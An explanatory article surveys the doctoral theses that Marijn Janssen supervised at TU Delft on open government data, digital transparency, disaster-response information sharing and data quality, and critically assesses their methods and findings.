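# Marijn Janssen's doctoral researchers at Delft and their work on data and AI in government

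## Whom did Janssen supervise at Delft, and what do their projects have in common?

Marijn Janssen is professor of ICT (information and communication technology) and Governance at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, where he heads the department of Engineering Systems and Services. He studies digital government, including how public bodies collect, share and publish data, and who controls the systems they use for it. According to the AMS Institute's profile *Marijn Janssen*, his interests now include AI, blockchain and quantum computing as well as open data. An older profile, TU Delft's *Marijn Janssen*, emphasises networks of public and private organisations that must work together despite differing aims, systems and technical readiness. Nearly all of nine doctoral theses he supervised, defended between 2011 and 2026, start from a version of that problem.

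### Promotors and copromotors

In the Dutch system, the promotor is the professor formally responsible for a doctorate, and the copromotor is the second supervisor, who often does the daily guidance. TU Delft Graduate School's *Code of Good Practice* (2012) gives every candidate at least one promotor, who is a full professor. The role rests on the *ius promovendi*, which TU Delft's *PhD Guidebook* describes as the legal right to supervise a candidate and confer the degree on behalf of the Board for Doctorates. A researcher below the rank of full professor could therefore guide a project from start to finish and still be listed second on the title page.

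The title pages of the three earliest theses list Janssen as "Dr. ir.", without a professor's title, under Yao-Hua Tan as promotor. Nitesh Bharosa's *Netcentric Information Orchestration* (2011) is about the information that police, fire brigades and medical services exchange during disasters. René Wagenaar, the professor who initiated the research, died at the beginning of the project. Bharosa's preface thanks Janssen first, as coach "before and during the project", and says that Tan joined at the final stage. Wagenaar also initiated the research behind Bram Klievink's *Unravelling Interdependence* (2011), on services that government and companies deliver jointly. Klievink calls Janssen the co-initiator and says Tan joined about halfway through. Anne Fleur van Veenstra's *IT-induced public sector transformation* (2012) had a third supervisor, Arre Zuurmond, and van Veenstra thanks Zuurmond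 and Janssen before Tan. Prefaces tend to be generous, but Bharosa and Klievink both say that Janssen was involved before Tan, which suggests that he did more than the title "copromotor" implies.

By 2015 he was a promotor himself. Dutch candidates defend a sheet of debatable statements together with the thesis, and Zuiderwijk's *Propositions accompanying the dissertation Open data infrastructures* (2015) carries his approval in that role. Anneke Zuiderwijk received the doctorate cum laude, according to TU Delft's *Anneke Zuiderwijk-van Eijk*. Five more theses followed:

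- Paul Brous's *Asset Management Data Infrastructures* (2019) is about the data that organisations need to maintain public infrastructure.
- Arie Purwanto's *Citizen Engagement with Open Government Data* (2021) asks why citizens take up the data that governments publish.
- Ricardo Matheus's *The Window Theory* (2024) deals with digital transparency, the insight into the workings of government that the public gains through digital means.
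- Ashraf Shaharudin's *Decoding Open Data Intermediation Business Models* (2025) turns to the intermediaries in open data.
- W. van Donge's *Public Information Infrastructure Stewardship* (2026) looks at the arrangements through which governments obtain data from others.

| Researcher | Thesis | Defence | Janssen's role | Other supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bharosa | *Netcentric Information Orchestration* | 24 January 2011 | Copromotor | Yao-Hua Tan (promotor) |
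| Klievink | *Unravelling Interdependence* | 13 December 2011 | Copromotor | Yao-Hua Tan (promotor) |
| van Veenstra | *IT-induced public sector transformation* | 6 July 2012 | Copromotor | Yao-Hua Tan (promotor), Arre Zuurmond |
| Zuiderwijk | *Open data infrastructures* | 29 October 2015 | Promotor | None named on the propositions sheet |
| Brous | *Asset Management Data Infrastructures* | 17 April 2019 | Promotor | Paulien Herder (promotor) |
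| Purwanto | *Citizen Engagement with Open Government Data* | 10 December 2021 | Promotor | Anneke Zuiderwijk (copromotor) |
| Matheus | *The Window Theory* | 10 September 2024 | Promotor | Tomasz Janowski (promotor) |
| Shaharudin | *Decoding Open Data Intermediation Business Models* | 2025 | Promotor | Bastiaan van Loenen (promotor) |
| van Donge | *Public Information Infrastructure Stewardship* | 28 May 2026 | Promotor | Nitesh Bharosa (promotor) |

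Agung Wahyudi also wrote with Janssen on the quality of big data, for instance in Wahyudi, Kuk and Janssen's *A Process Pattern Model for Tackling and Improving Big Data Quality* (2018). Wahyudi's author page in the TU Delft repository, *A. Wahyudi*, lists seven works, apparently all papers, and no thesis.

### How a project runs

Much of this work concerns open government data, meaning data such as maps, weather records and pollution measurements that public bodies publish for anyone to use and reuse. TU Delft's *Open data/open government*, a page from about 2013, counts 6,000 such datasets in the Netherlands and 900,000 in the United States, and quotes Janssen comparing the search for the right one to looking for needles in haystacks. Two years later, one of Zuiderwijk's propositions was that the number of datasets kept rising, but evidence that people were getting more value from them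 remained limited.

Several of the researchers approached problems of this kind with design science, which involves building something, such as a system or a set of rules for designers, and testing whether it solves a practical problem. The main product is often a list of design principles, which are general instructions to people who build systems, such as "show users how reliable each item of data is". The researchers try to test these principles in some way, because one that sounds sensible can still fail in a real control room or on a real data portal.

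The researchers tend to review the literature first, then study a few organisations closely, draw a set of principles or a model from both, and try it out. Bharosa describes this order as four cycles: a rigor cycle that builds the theory, a relevance cycle of field research, a design cycle that turns both into a design theory, and an evaluation cycle with a prototype and a quasi-experiment. Klievink went from literature to case studies, including one at the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, then to a framework for coordinating public and private service providers, and then to a simulation game and a software demonstrator. Matheus spread the work over four published papers. The first reviews the literature on what helps or hinders transparency, and the last offers design principles to software designers.

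A quasi-experiment compares conditions without assigning participants to them at random, so researchers can run one with existing groups of professionals or students. However, a difference between two groups may come from the people in them rather than the system under test. Bharosa used the method in a disaster game. Zuiderwijk used it to study open data and later deposited the processed data in a public archive, where others can rework the analysis (Zuiderwijk-van Eijk, 2018, *Open Data Infrastructures*). Fernando Kleiman, who earned a Delft doctorate in September 2021 and now lectures in the same section, also used it. According to TU Delft's list of open data researchers, Kleiman tested a game meant to change civil servants' attitudes to open data.

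Van Veenstra and Purwanto set out to explain something rather than build it. Scholars disagree over whether information technology has transformed government or left most of it unchanged, and Van Veenstra wanted to know which factors determine the outcome. The thesis draws on contingency theory, in which an organisation's best structure depends on its circumstances, and on structuration theory, in which people's actions and the structures around them keep shaping each other. Van Veenstra studied two Dutch cases, Standard Business Reporting, a scheme for reporting by businesses to government, and the *Omgevingsvergunning*, an environmental permit, and then surveyed municipalities. Purwanto looked for a model that explains citizens' intention to use open government data, and tested it statistically on survey answers.

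Brous's thesis is harder to classify. Brous states in the abstract that the aim is to better understand how organisations manage infrastructure with the Internet of Things (devices that send data over the internet). The main method is exploratory case studies, which Brous examines from three perspectives. One of these is data governance, which sets out who makes decisions about an organisation's data, who maintains it and who is accountable for it. But the thesis also contains design principles, a formal model and a round of test cases, and its second half alone would probably be classed as design science. Across the group, the projects seem to share an order of work more consistently than they share a design science approach.

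Brous's project also shows how close some of the researchers were to the organizations they studied. It began while Brous was working at Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch agency for national roads and waterways, which paid for the research and supplied both an exploratory case and a test case. This gave Brous access that an outsider would have struggled to get, but also more reason to see the agency's problems as the agency saw them. The other cases, at a water authority, a municipality and the grid operator Stedin, partly offset this.

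The theses all deal with coordination between parties who depend on one another's data. Bharosa's title refers to "orchestration", Klievink's to "coordinating public-private service networks", and Zuiderwijk's subtitle to an infrastructure "to enhance the coordination of open data use". Zuiderwijk compares the use of open data to badminton doubles, in which players reach their goals only by coordinating. This is close to the problem in Janssen's older profile, with citizens and data users added to the network of agencies and firms.

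Some research methods also carried over from earlier projects to later ones. Bharosa and Zuiderwijk both refer to "kernel theories", existing theories from other fields that a design draws on. Another of Zuiderwijk's propositions is that case researchers should put themselves in their subjects' position and carry out the same activities, as well as interviewing people. Purwanto, whose copromotor was Zuiderwijk, did this by joining a team at a Dutch hackathon, an event where teams build things with data in a short time. Purwanto's thesis lists the possible bias of participant observation among its limitations.

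### How the approach spread

Purwanto had a master's degree in accounting from Indonesia, and a Delft representative at an education fair had said that admission would be impossible without an engineering degree. Purwanto then used the research-sharing site ResearchGate to ask Janssen for a 2015 paper comparing open data benchmarks, which Janssen and Zuiderwijk had written with two others. After reading it, Purwanto asked to do a doctorate under Janssen. An Indonesian state education fund later paid for the research.

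Much of this work appeared in joint papers. TU Delft's list of Zuiderwijk's publications includes several with Janssen, including one on whether open data policies reach their objectives and another on commercial value. Satrio, Kleiman and Janssen (2026) continued this line of research with *Open Data Platforms Engagement*, a review of what draws citizens to open data platforms and what keeps them away.

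A good number of the group's papers appeared in *Government Information Quarterly*, a leading journal in the field. Janssen is its co-editor-in-chief, according to ICEGOV's conference biography *Marijn Janssen*. His TU Delft staff page, *Prof.dr.ir. M.F.W.H.A. (Marijn) Janssen*, lists a 2021 award for one of the ten most cited papers in the journal's history. Those citations are stronger evidence of outside approval than acceptance by a journal he co-edits, because they show that many other researchers found the work useful or at least had to deal with it.

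European projects provided money and partners for the research. Zuiderwijk worked within ENGAGE, a three-year project that started in 2011 and aimed to build a single infrastructure where researchers and citizens could find, combine and visualise data from governments and research agencies. Zuiderwijk contrasted this general-purpose design with the habit of building separate apps for rain or traffic. Matheus wrote within two later projects, OpenGovIntelligence (under the EU's research programme, Horizon 2020) and CAP4CITY (under its education programme, Erasmus+). The funding helps explain why the theses lean towards tools and advice that public bodies can use.

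At Delft, the work is most visible in the Open Data Research Lab, which Zuiderwijk manages. TU Delft now also calls it the Open Data for Digital and Social Inclusion Lab. Its stated mission is to show what research the faculty does on the topic, and it is more a showcase than a laboratory. TU Delft describes the lab's perspective as socio-technical, combining engineering with the social sciences and humanities, and as "multi-actor", covering governments, companies and citizens. Its members include Janssen, Bharosa, Kleiman and Liubov Pilshchikova, a doctoral researcher who uses design science to study how non-profit organisations make government data more usable. They also include an energy modeller and a philosopher of science, so a "Delft school" around Janssen, if there is one, would include only some of the lab's members.

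Janssen was an instructor of the online course "Open Data Governance and Use". TU Delft's *Does Open and Big Data Governance Result in Better Decisions?* advertises the course alongside his research on big data and decisions. Zuiderwijk teaches on the course platform edX, where the page *Anneke Zuiderwijk* lists open data and open government as areas of expertise.

Some of Janssen's former students have since become supervisors. Purwanto never met the mentor the university had officially assigned and writes that Zuiderwijk, though ten years younger, filled that role. Bharosa sat on the doctoral committees of Purwanto and Matheus and is now professor of GovTech, the technology products and services that people and companies use to deal with public bodies.

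In May 2026 Bharosa and Janssen were joint promotors of van Donge's thesis, fifteen years after Janssen had been copromotor of Bharosa's. Van Donge starts from the fact that citizens, companies, research institutes and data platforms hold much of the data that governments need for their public duties. Over the past decade governments and these parties have set up public information infrastructures to exchange it. The older projects were mostly about how to design such infrastructures, while van Donge studies who looks after them once they exist. Van Donge argues that a temporary technical solution or a one-off agreement between institutions is not enough, because the surroundings keep changing and somebody has to keep the infrastructure aligned with them. Van Donge calls this continuing work stewardship, describes the forms it commonly takes, and holds that there is no universal blueprint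 for it.

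## What did the research on open data and transparency find?

### The five myths

After 2009 governments began to publish data in large quantities, expecting economic growth, new services and more public trust in return. Janssen, Charalabidis and Zuiderwijk (2012), in *Benefits, Adoption Barriers and Myths of Open Data and Open Government*, argued that much of this expectation rested on myths, meaning statements that people use to justify a policy although no evidence supports them. They held a group session with nine people in June 2011 and then interviewed 14, including officials from Dutch ministries and the municipality of The Hague, and people who used the data themselves. They identified five myths:

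1. Publishing data will automatically yield benefits.
2. Governments should publish all information without restriction.
3. Governments only need to put their data online.
4. Everyone can make use of open data.
5. Open data will result in open government.

They argued that publishing data does not automatically bring benefits, because data gains value only when somebody uses it. To use a dataset, a person has to know that it exists, find it, learn what its figures mean, judge whether they are correct, and have the time and statistical knowledge to draw a conclusion. If any step fails, nobody benefits, and data on a public website can stay private in practice. Officials who think they only need to put data online overlook the work of describing and cleaning it. One interviewee said, "Preferably we can just drop the data".

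Publishing all data conflicts with privacy law, and some Dutch agencies got part of their income from fees for data they would have had to give away. Published data can also mislead: interviewees mentioned secondary school data that was supposed to show how good each school was but instead showed its scores on whatever was easy to measure.

In their work on open government, Janssen and colleagues pointed out that a government learns from the public only if it has a way to receive and act on feedback. They found little sign of such a process. One interviewee said that agencies released only relatively safe data, and that "some of them even hope that the data will not be discovered". Openness could also lower trust, for instance if people read council minutes and found the discussion shocking.

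Fourteen interviews in one country are limited evidence, and the researchers formulated the myths themselves. But several of the myths are sweeping claims, with words like "automatically" and "everyone", so a few good counterexamples are enough to refute them. The interviews don't show how often publishing data brings benefits, or which obstacle matters most.

### Why data went unused, and Zuiderwijk's remedy

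Zuiderwijk's thesis addressed problems with the use of open data. Publishers and users of the data had little contact. According to *A Coordination Theory Perspective to Improve the Use of Open Data*, publishers did not learn how people reused their data, and users' results rarely fed back into policy. One proposition Zuiderwijk defended in 2015 was that better decisions would require shifting attention from publishing data to using it.

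Zuiderwijk divided the use of open data into five activities: finding data, analysing it, visualising it, discussing it and assessing its quality. Each activity had its own obstacles. For example, data was scattered across many sites, and agencies described it in different terms. Users often didn't know the context in which an agency had collected the data, so they could easily misread it. Most portals offered little beyond uploading and downloading files.

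The proposed remedy was an infrastructure with three additions:

- Metadata is information about a dataset, such as who collected it, when, and by what method. It helps people find data and interpret it correctly. Zuiderwijk argued that agencies should record the context at the same time as they collect the data.
- Interaction mechanisms let users request a dataset, report an error, discuss a finding or attach a publication based on the data. The agency can then correct mistakes, and later users benefit from earlier work.
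- Quality indicators let users rate a dataset on points such as accuracy and completeness, and describe what they used it for. The purpose matters because data that are good enough for a rough map may be useless for a budget calculation.

The ENGAGE project built a prototype with these features, which also gathered datasets from several government portals and translated search terms into other languages.

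### The three quasi-experiments

Zuiderwijk, Janssen and Susha (2016), in *Improving the speed and ease of open data use*, tested the prototype at Delft in March and April 2014. The participants were 19 third-year bachelor's students, 72 first-year master's students and 36 professional users of open data. Of the students, 50 used the prototype and a control group of 41 used another open data site. That site had basic metadata and quality scores for some datasets, but no way to discuss data or give feedback. All the professionals used the prototype because there were too few to split.

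Each session lasted a little over an hour and a half. Participants first filled in a questionnaire (the pre-test) about their background and the open data sites they already knew. They then spent 30 to 50 minutes on tasks covering the five activities, while observers watched and the researchers recorded the time. They finished with a questionnaire (the post-test) about how well the site had enabled them to do the tasks, with answers from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

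| Activity | Students, control site: before → after | Students, prototype: before → after | Professionals, prototype: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding data | 4.89 → 4.25 | 4.83 → 5.45 | 4.70 → 4.93 |
| Analysing data | 4.72 → 4.14 | 4.74 → 5.67 | 4.48 → 4.86 |
| Visualising data | 4.52 → 3.21 | 4.50 → 5.22 | 4.36 → 4.43 |
| Discussing data | 4.39 → 2.16 | 3.94 → 4.95 | 3.22 → 4.45 |
| Assessing quality | 4.31 → 2.45 | 3.87 → 5.63 | 2.90 → 4.48 |

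Students with the prototype found all five kinds of task significantly easier than students in the control group. They also took less time, 29 minutes on average compared with 42. The professionals needed 27 minutes, but their ratings rose less, and hardly at all for visualisation.

These differences are large, but part of them comes from an uneven comparison. The control site had no discussion features, so students who had to discuss data on it were bound to struggle. Its server also failed for some students, mostly during the visualisation tasks. The average times for the five activities differ by eleven minutes in total, seven of which come from discussion and visualisation. Finding data is probably the fairest comparison, since both sites had a search function and the two groups of students started from almost the same rating. The prototype still scored more than a point higher on that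 activity.

The "before" column records what participants thought of other sites they had used, so the change from before to after is a comparison with their past experience and does not measure learning or improvement.

Zuiderwijk and colleagues in one place call the division of the students random, but elsewhere they explain that the students chose their own seats and that the seat decided the group. Nobody knew this in advance, so students could not deliberately choose a group. But friends tend to sit together, and the groups did differ. Among the master's students, 34 per cent of the control group came from southern Asia, compared with 5 per cent of the prototype group, and more of the control group had never used open data. Zuiderwijk and colleagues conclude that nationality does not explain the results, though the groups may have differed in other ways that the study did not measure.

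A larger problem is that the prototype combined all three additions with a different interface. In the control group, 63 per cent said their interface made the tasks harder, and complained of tiny symbols and confusing menus. Students praised the prototype for its big, clear buttons. The experiments therefore support the prototype as a whole, but do not show how much of the gain came from metadata, interaction, quality indicators or better buttons.

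The researchers also measured ease and speed without checking whether people's answers were right. Zuiderwijk had identified misreading as one of the main dangers, and a person can misread a dataset quickly and easily. The sessions were too short to show whether people would come back. Ratings and discussions are of little use until many people contribute, as the researchers acknowledge, and no course requires people to use a real portal, as one did in the study.

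### The Window Theory

Matheus asked what people learn about government from open data. Officials know more about their own work than the public does. Economists study this kind of imbalance as a principal-agent problem, in which a principal (here, the public) delegates a task to an agent (the government). Matheus treats open data as a window into government. What people see through it depends on who looks, when they look and how. A statistician and a newcomer can open the same budget file and understand it quite differently.

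Matheus and Janssen (2019), in *A Systematic Literature Study to Unravel Transparency Enabled by Open Government Data*, built the Window Theory from 73 papers on public administration and information systems. They found 42 factors that help or hinder transparency, such as free access, up-to-date data, officials' resistance and agency size. They also listed eight expected effects, including accountability, trust, less corruption and loss of privacy. Only 16 of the papers contained an explicit model, and none of those models had more than 16 factors. The relevant factors also seemed to vary with the purpose. The papers linked 35 of the 42 factors to fighting corruption, but only 27 to accountability.

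Matheus and Janssen call the result "not a tested theory", and it is closer to a checklist. The number of papers that mention a factor measures how much attention researchers have given it, which may have little to do with its effect. The theory would also be hard to refute as it stands, because almost any outcome fits a list of 42 factors whose importance depends on the context. Designers can use it as a reminder of things they might otherwise forget.

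### How more data can show less

One item on the list is information overload, which Matheus uses to explain how a portal with many datasets can make a government less transparent. Suppose a resident wants to know how often the city inspects restaurants. On a small portal, a search for "inspection" returns five datasets, and the resident opens all five and finds the right one. The city then publishes everything it has, and the same search returns a hundred datasets with vague titles, covering bridges, lifts and school kitchens, with several versions of each. If the resident opens ten at random and then gives up, the chance of finding the right one has fallen from certainty to one in ten, even though the city has published far more data.

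The numbers are invented, but one student using the prototype in the Delft experiments had the same problem, complaining that the "huge number of datasets make search become hard". Good titles, filters and metadata would help by moving the right dataset up the list. But a city that measured its success by counting datasets would have no reason to notice the problem. Janssen and colleagues had already criticised this measure in 2012.

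### The survey of 218 users

Matheus used three case studies to narrow down the factors that might matter to users, then surveyed people in five countries who used applications built on open government data. Matheus analysed the 218 responses with structural equation modelling, a statistical method for estimating how several things measured by questionnaire are related. People found an application more useful when they thought it worked well, saved them effort and made government transparent, though transparency mattered less than the other two.

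Matheus takes this to mean that people treat transparency as a way to get answers to their questions, preferably without consulting several datasets. This fits the 2012 paper, which described working with data as an obstacle users have to get past.

An app can be useful and popular while showing very little of what government does. Its designer also decides in advance what users will see. Raw data are harder to use but let people look for things the designer left out, so Matheus recommends publishing both apps and raw data. Case studies of dashboards in two smart cities led to a similar warning that, although dashboards can improve accountability, a poor one can mislead people and lower their trust.

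The survey's respondents already used such applications, and people who have never tried one may want different things. The survey also shows only which opinions are correlated, so it doesn't show that better functions would make an application more useful.

### Transparency-by-design and the 16 principles

Much of the work of opening data comes from the way agencies store it. A database may mix publishable facts with personal details, and somebody has to separate them by hand before each release. In *Transparency-by-design as a foundation for open government*, Janssen, Matheus and colleagues (2017) proposed that the designers of a system consider transparency in every phase. The system would store sensitive and non-sensitive data separately and record the metadata from the moment of collection. It could then publish relevant data automatically, in a form that people can understand, without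 further work by officials.

This would remove a common excuse for not publishing, but two difficulties remain. Combining datasets that are harmless on their own can sometimes reveal a person's identity, so separating names from the rest does not always protect privacy. Somebody also still has to decide which data are "relevant", because a system that automatically opened everything non-sensitive could easily produce the overloaded portal described above. Janssen and colleagues partly address this by defining what transparency should achieve before collecting data. However, their article is an editorial proposing an idea, and they did not build or test a system.

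Matheus, Janssen and Janowski (2021) made transparency-by-design one of 16 design principles in *Design principles for creating digital transparency in government*. They found 364 barriers to transparency in 50 articles, reduced them to 42, and searched the literature again for principles that could help overcome them. They then interviewed nine designers, three from each of three projects. Belgium's Flemish Environment Agency was building an application to check its permit policy and compare companies' pollution. The English borough of Trafford wanted to support decisions about unemployment. Ireland's Marine Institute was making data from its network of tide gauges more useful to businesses and programmers.

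| Principle | What it asks designers to do | Designers who used it, of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Separate sensitive data at the source | 9 |
| Metadata | Include what people need to understand the data | 9 |
| Data access | Offer the data through different technical protocols | 8 |
| Standardized formats | Use common formats | 8 |
| Interoperability | Make data and systems work together | 8 |
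| Visualization | Show different views of the data | 7 |
| Data persistency | Keep data unaltered and their history traceable | 7 |
| Opening of raw data | Publish the unprocessed data too | 7 |
| Openness | Show how decisions come about and who takes part | 6 |
| Feedback mechanisms | Let users respond to providers and policymakers | 6 |
| Data abstraction | Fit levels of access to different users | 6 |
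| Data quality rating | Check and rate the quality of data | 6 |
| Gradation of detail | Support more and less detailed views | 6 |
| Transparency-by-design | Open data automatically | 5 |
| Comprehension | Avoid jargon | 4 |
| Stewardship | Make somebody responsible for transparency | 3 |

A software project alone cannot carry out most of the principles at the bottom of the table. To make somebody responsible for data, an agency has to change how it divides its work, and one designer said the impact of this would be "major, if well done". Matheus and colleagues conclude that agencies should organise themselves for transparency before they build systems for it. This is probably their most useful finding, and it anticipates van Donge's later work on stewardship.

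The interviews give less support to any ranking of the principles by importance. The authors plot importance twice, once against ease of use and once against impact on the organisation, and half of the principles have different importance ratings in the two charts. Transparency-by-design, privacy, openness, comprehension, standard formats and quality ratings are less important in one chart and highly important in the other. Feedback and visualisation move in the opposite direction. The authors suggest that some principles matter little to a single project but a great deal to the organisation behind it. This is plausible, but with nine respondents it is hard to rule out that the ranking is unstable.

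More importantly, all nine were designers. They could say which principles they had used and how difficult these were to apply, but not whether the public saw more of government as a result. Their answers therefore support the principles' relevance and practicality, but the effect on transparency is still unknown.

### Who engages, and who benefits

Purwanto's model of citizens' intentions adds their motives to research that had mostly looked at portals and agencies. Those motives matter because even a well-designed portal needs people who want to use it. People do not always do what they intend, so the model is better evidence of willingness than of use.

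Gijs van Maanen raises a more basic objection, arguing that open data distributes resources rather than communicates. If publishing data is communication, it succeeds when people understand what government is telling them, and the natural remedies are plainer language and better metadata. Treating it as distribution means asking who gets the data, who can profit from it and who bears the cost, since even a perfectly clear portal could mainly benefit companies with their own data analysts.

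Some of the Delft findings partly address this objection. Janssen and colleagues warned in 2012 that open data might widen the gap between people with and without digital skills, and quoted an interviewee who said that use was "limited to the happy few". Their point about agencies losing income from fees also concerns distribution. The survey result gives van Maanen some support, since people who value an application mainly for its functions and efficiency seem to treat data as a resource. If tools like Zuiderwijk's prototype reduce the skill and time needed to use data, more people could in principle benefit.

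The experiments compared average ratings and times among students and professionals at a technical university, all of whom had attended presentations on open data. They did not show whether the prototype helped people with few skills more than those who were already capable. A tool that helps both groups equally would not narrow the gap between them. The 16 principles cover how designers can open data to different users, but not how to divide the gains between a resident and a company, or who should pay when an agency loses its fees.

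Zuiderwijk's interaction mechanisms are the best argument for seeing open data as communication, because they would let users respond. The experiments showed that people could post comments and rate data, but no agency had to read the comments or change anything in response.

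## What did the research on data quality and data governance find?

### Why agencies' systems fail together

The open data research was about outsiders who tried to use data that governments had published. Bharosa, Wahyudi and Brous each studied problems that organisations have with their own data or with each other's.

Bharosa studied disaster response. Dutch police, fire brigades and medical services each have an information system that works well enough for their daily work. In a disaster they have to combine these systems at short notice, and the systems are often incompatible. Nobody can fully plan the flow of information in advance, because a firefighter may report one fact and need another a minute later. Information also follows the chain of command, and commanders tell subordinates only what they think the subordinates need to know. A fact may therefore have to go up one hierarchy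 and down another before an ambulance crew hears it.

Bharosa observed 22 exercises in three Dutch regions, analysed 153 usable surveys and interviewed 16 senior system architects. The surveys covered information quality (how correct, complete, timely, relevant and consistent information is for its user) and system quality (such as access and response time). Relief workers were fairly satisfied overall but sometimes had trouble with access, speed and completeness. The architects were mostly trying to make their databases work together and saw information quality as a concern for later.

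Relief workers in Gelderland had four applications and rated information overload at 4.24 out of 7. Those in Rotterdam had one, CEDRIC, and rated overload at 3.15. In Delfland they used whiteboards and rated overload at only 2.79, probably because a single coordinator decided what went on the boards. But the whiteboards were slow. Bharosa warns that the exercises differed too much for a strict comparison, though the ratings suggest that faster systems can also increase overload.

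### What "netcentric information orchestration" changes

Bharosa's remedy, "netcentric information orchestration", draws on coordination theory and on military ideas about sharing information across a network. Each team already had an information manager, who mostly took notes and wrote situation reports. Bharosa wanted to turn this person into an "orchestrator", who searches the whole network for information, checks it and passes it on to whoever needs it, even if they haven't asked, so that they don't have to contact every source themselves.

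The chain of command would still make the decisions, but information would no longer have to pass through it. Agencies could keep their own applications and would stay responsible for their data. Bharosa also expected companies to be more willing to open sensitive databases to a few certified orchestrators than to every relief worker.

Bharosa developed this into ten design principles and applied them in a web-based prototype called DIOS. The first version crashed during a trial with students. The second was more stable but dropped the personalised screens and showed everyone the same page.

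### The disaster game

In March 2010, 24 professional relief workers played a game at the Dutch Police Academy, with teams in separate rooms. The first round simulated a fire at a warehouse complex, and the teams communicated through emailed reports and through paper forms delivered by a "mailman". The second simulated a fire in a university building next to a chemistry lab, and the orchestrators used DIOS. Each round lasted 45 minutes and ended with a survey, to which 22 people gave usable responses.

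The first round produced the kind of failures Bharosa had seen in the field. The order to help evacuate reached the police nine minutes after it reached the fire brigade, which had already started without them. A medical commander reported eight deaths but didn't say when they were counted or how the people had died.

| Quality, rated from 1 to 7 | Old method | DIOS | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
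| Timeliness | 3.80 | 4.29 | 0.009 |
| Correctness | 4.33 | 5.00 | 0.041 |
| Accessibility | 2.47 | 4.53 | 0.001 |
| Response time | 2.15 | 3.75 | 0.027 |
| Completeness | 3.46 | 3.71 | 0.334 |
| Consistency | 4.63 | 4.00 | 0.050 |

Bharosa reports significant gains in timeliness, correctness, accessibility and response time. Consistency became significantly worse, perhaps because a shared screen exposed contradictions that people had missed. "Significant" here means a p-value of 0.05 or below, the threshold researchers usually use. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good.

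However, all participants used the old method first and DIOS second, and played the same role both times. By the second round they knew the game, their tasks and their teammates, so practice may explain part of the gain. Bharosa acknowledges this learning effect and says there was too little time to avoid it. A second group that started with DIOS would have helped separate the effect of practice from the effect of the system.

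The printed statistics are also inconsistent. Bharosa used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, in which the z-value determines the p-value. The z-values for timeliness (−1.017) and response time (−1.022) both correspond to a p-value of about 0.31, and the z-value for correctness corresponds to about 0.07. At least some of the printed numbers must therefore be wrong, but it is hard to tell which without the raw data.

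Bharosa also calls the first-round scale for response time unreliable, because people's answers to its questions were inconsistent, but still counts the result among the gains. The scales for timeliness and accessibility used partly different questions in the two rounds. Accessibility is the most convincing of the four gains because it rose by two points, which is probably more than a changed question could explain.

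The observers' notes are more useful for judging the separate principles:

| Principle | What happened in the game |
|---|---|
| Keep one shared, updated pool of information | Everybody had the latest report, but most requests for information went unanswered |
| Let people rate the quality of information | Ratings helped people judge reliability, but some hesitated over a warning about explosive chemicals with a low rating |
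| Give orchestrators access to outside sources | They seldom used it |
| Sort information into categories | The categories did not suit every agency |
| Show changes quickly | A modest display worked without disturbing meetings |
| Reduce the number of screens | People saved time but complained about irrelevant information |
| Keep information in a library | Few people consulted it in such a short game |
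| Assign people to scan the surroundings | The orchestrators were too busy to do much of this |
| Reuse information | People made fewer repeated requests |
| Make the source responsible for updates | Too few organisations took part for a full test |

Some of the principles conflict. Giving everybody the same screen makes it easier to share an understanding of the disaster, but it also shows each person a lot of information that only others need. The player acting as mayor complained that the constant updates distracted the team from making decisions.

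Some workers also made decisions outside their mandate. Fire crews in the field used DIOS to raise the official alarm level to 3, which annoyed commanders who thought the decision was not up to the crews. Bharosa suggests rules or an "overruling" function for such cases. Either would solve the immediate problem but would also bring back some of the hierarchy that the system was meant to bypass.

### Netcentric working in practice

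Meanwhile the Dutch government was introducing its own netcentric system. In 2005 an advisory committee had found that information often failed to reach the people who needed it, and seven of the country's safety regions, which organise disaster response, began to experiment with a system called CEDRIC. A 2010 law then required every region to share a common picture of a crisis within a set time. Bharosa thought that CEDRIC was too centralised and that it fully met only one of the ten principles and partly met another. The events that followed therefore test netcentric working in general rather than Bharosa's design.

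Wolbers, Treurniet and Boersma (2023), in *A Decade of Netcentric Crisis Management*, found that the netcentric method worked fairly well among a limited number of organisations that knew it and each other. It worked less well in larger or improvised networks, including during the COVID-19 pandemic. Organisations that don't know each other are often reluctant to share information, and those without the system or trained staff are hard to include. By the time information managers have combined everybody's view of a crisis, the crisis has often changed. Treurniet had advised on the system's introduction, so the review draws on inside knowledge but is less independent.

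Wolbers and colleagues also help explain the trouble over the alarm level. Military netcentric doctrine relies on "self-synchronisation", in which units choose their own actions within the aim their commander has set. A civil crisis has no such commander, and a municipality, a water board and an electricity company may have conflicting goals. Wolbers and colleagues report that nobody has found a robust civil alternative. Bharosa's fire crews had the information to act on their own, but the teams had not agreed which decisions they could take. Further progress may therefore depend more on settling how these organisations decide together than on exchanging information.

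### Wahyudi on big data of uneven quality

Wahyudi and colleagues moved from emergencies to a company's routine work. They proposed "process patterns", reusable series of steps for recurring problems, so that organisations wouldn't have to work out how to repair each poor dataset from scratch. Over nine months, they interviewed and shadowed staff at PT Telekomunikasi Indonesia, the country's largest telecom company, and analysed seven marketing programmes. The company paid for part of the research.

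With good data, an analyst finds a dataset, retrieves it, prepares it and analyses it. Each of the four patterns adds steps for a different defect:

- Data may be wrong or biased, as when fake accounts post complaints on social media. The analyst first assesses their accuracy and then removes the bad entries.
- Data may be hard to interpret because suppliers use different terms or formulas. The company then has to agree on definitions and convert the figures.
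- Data may be hard to reach because of technical limits or privacy rules. The company can copy them to a central store, control access and hide personal details.
- Data may have no obvious use. Analysts then need a model of how the data could help with a decision, and a description of what they contain.

Dropped calls show how the second pattern works. The company's network had machines from several vendors, and each vendor calculated the rate of dropped calls differently. Suppose that customers in two regions each try to make 1,000 calls, of which 800 connect and 40 of those then drop. One vendor divides the 40 by all attempts and reports 4 per cent, while the other divides it by connected calls and reports 5 per cent. A marketing manager could conclude that the second network was worse, although the two performed identically. (These numbers are invented.)

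Cleaning the data in the usual way would not help, because neither figure is an error. Under the pattern, the company and its vendors first agree on one definition. Analysts then record what each field means, connect the vendors' systems, and recalculate the rates before comparing the regions. This takes more time at the start, but the company can reuse the definition for the next campaign.

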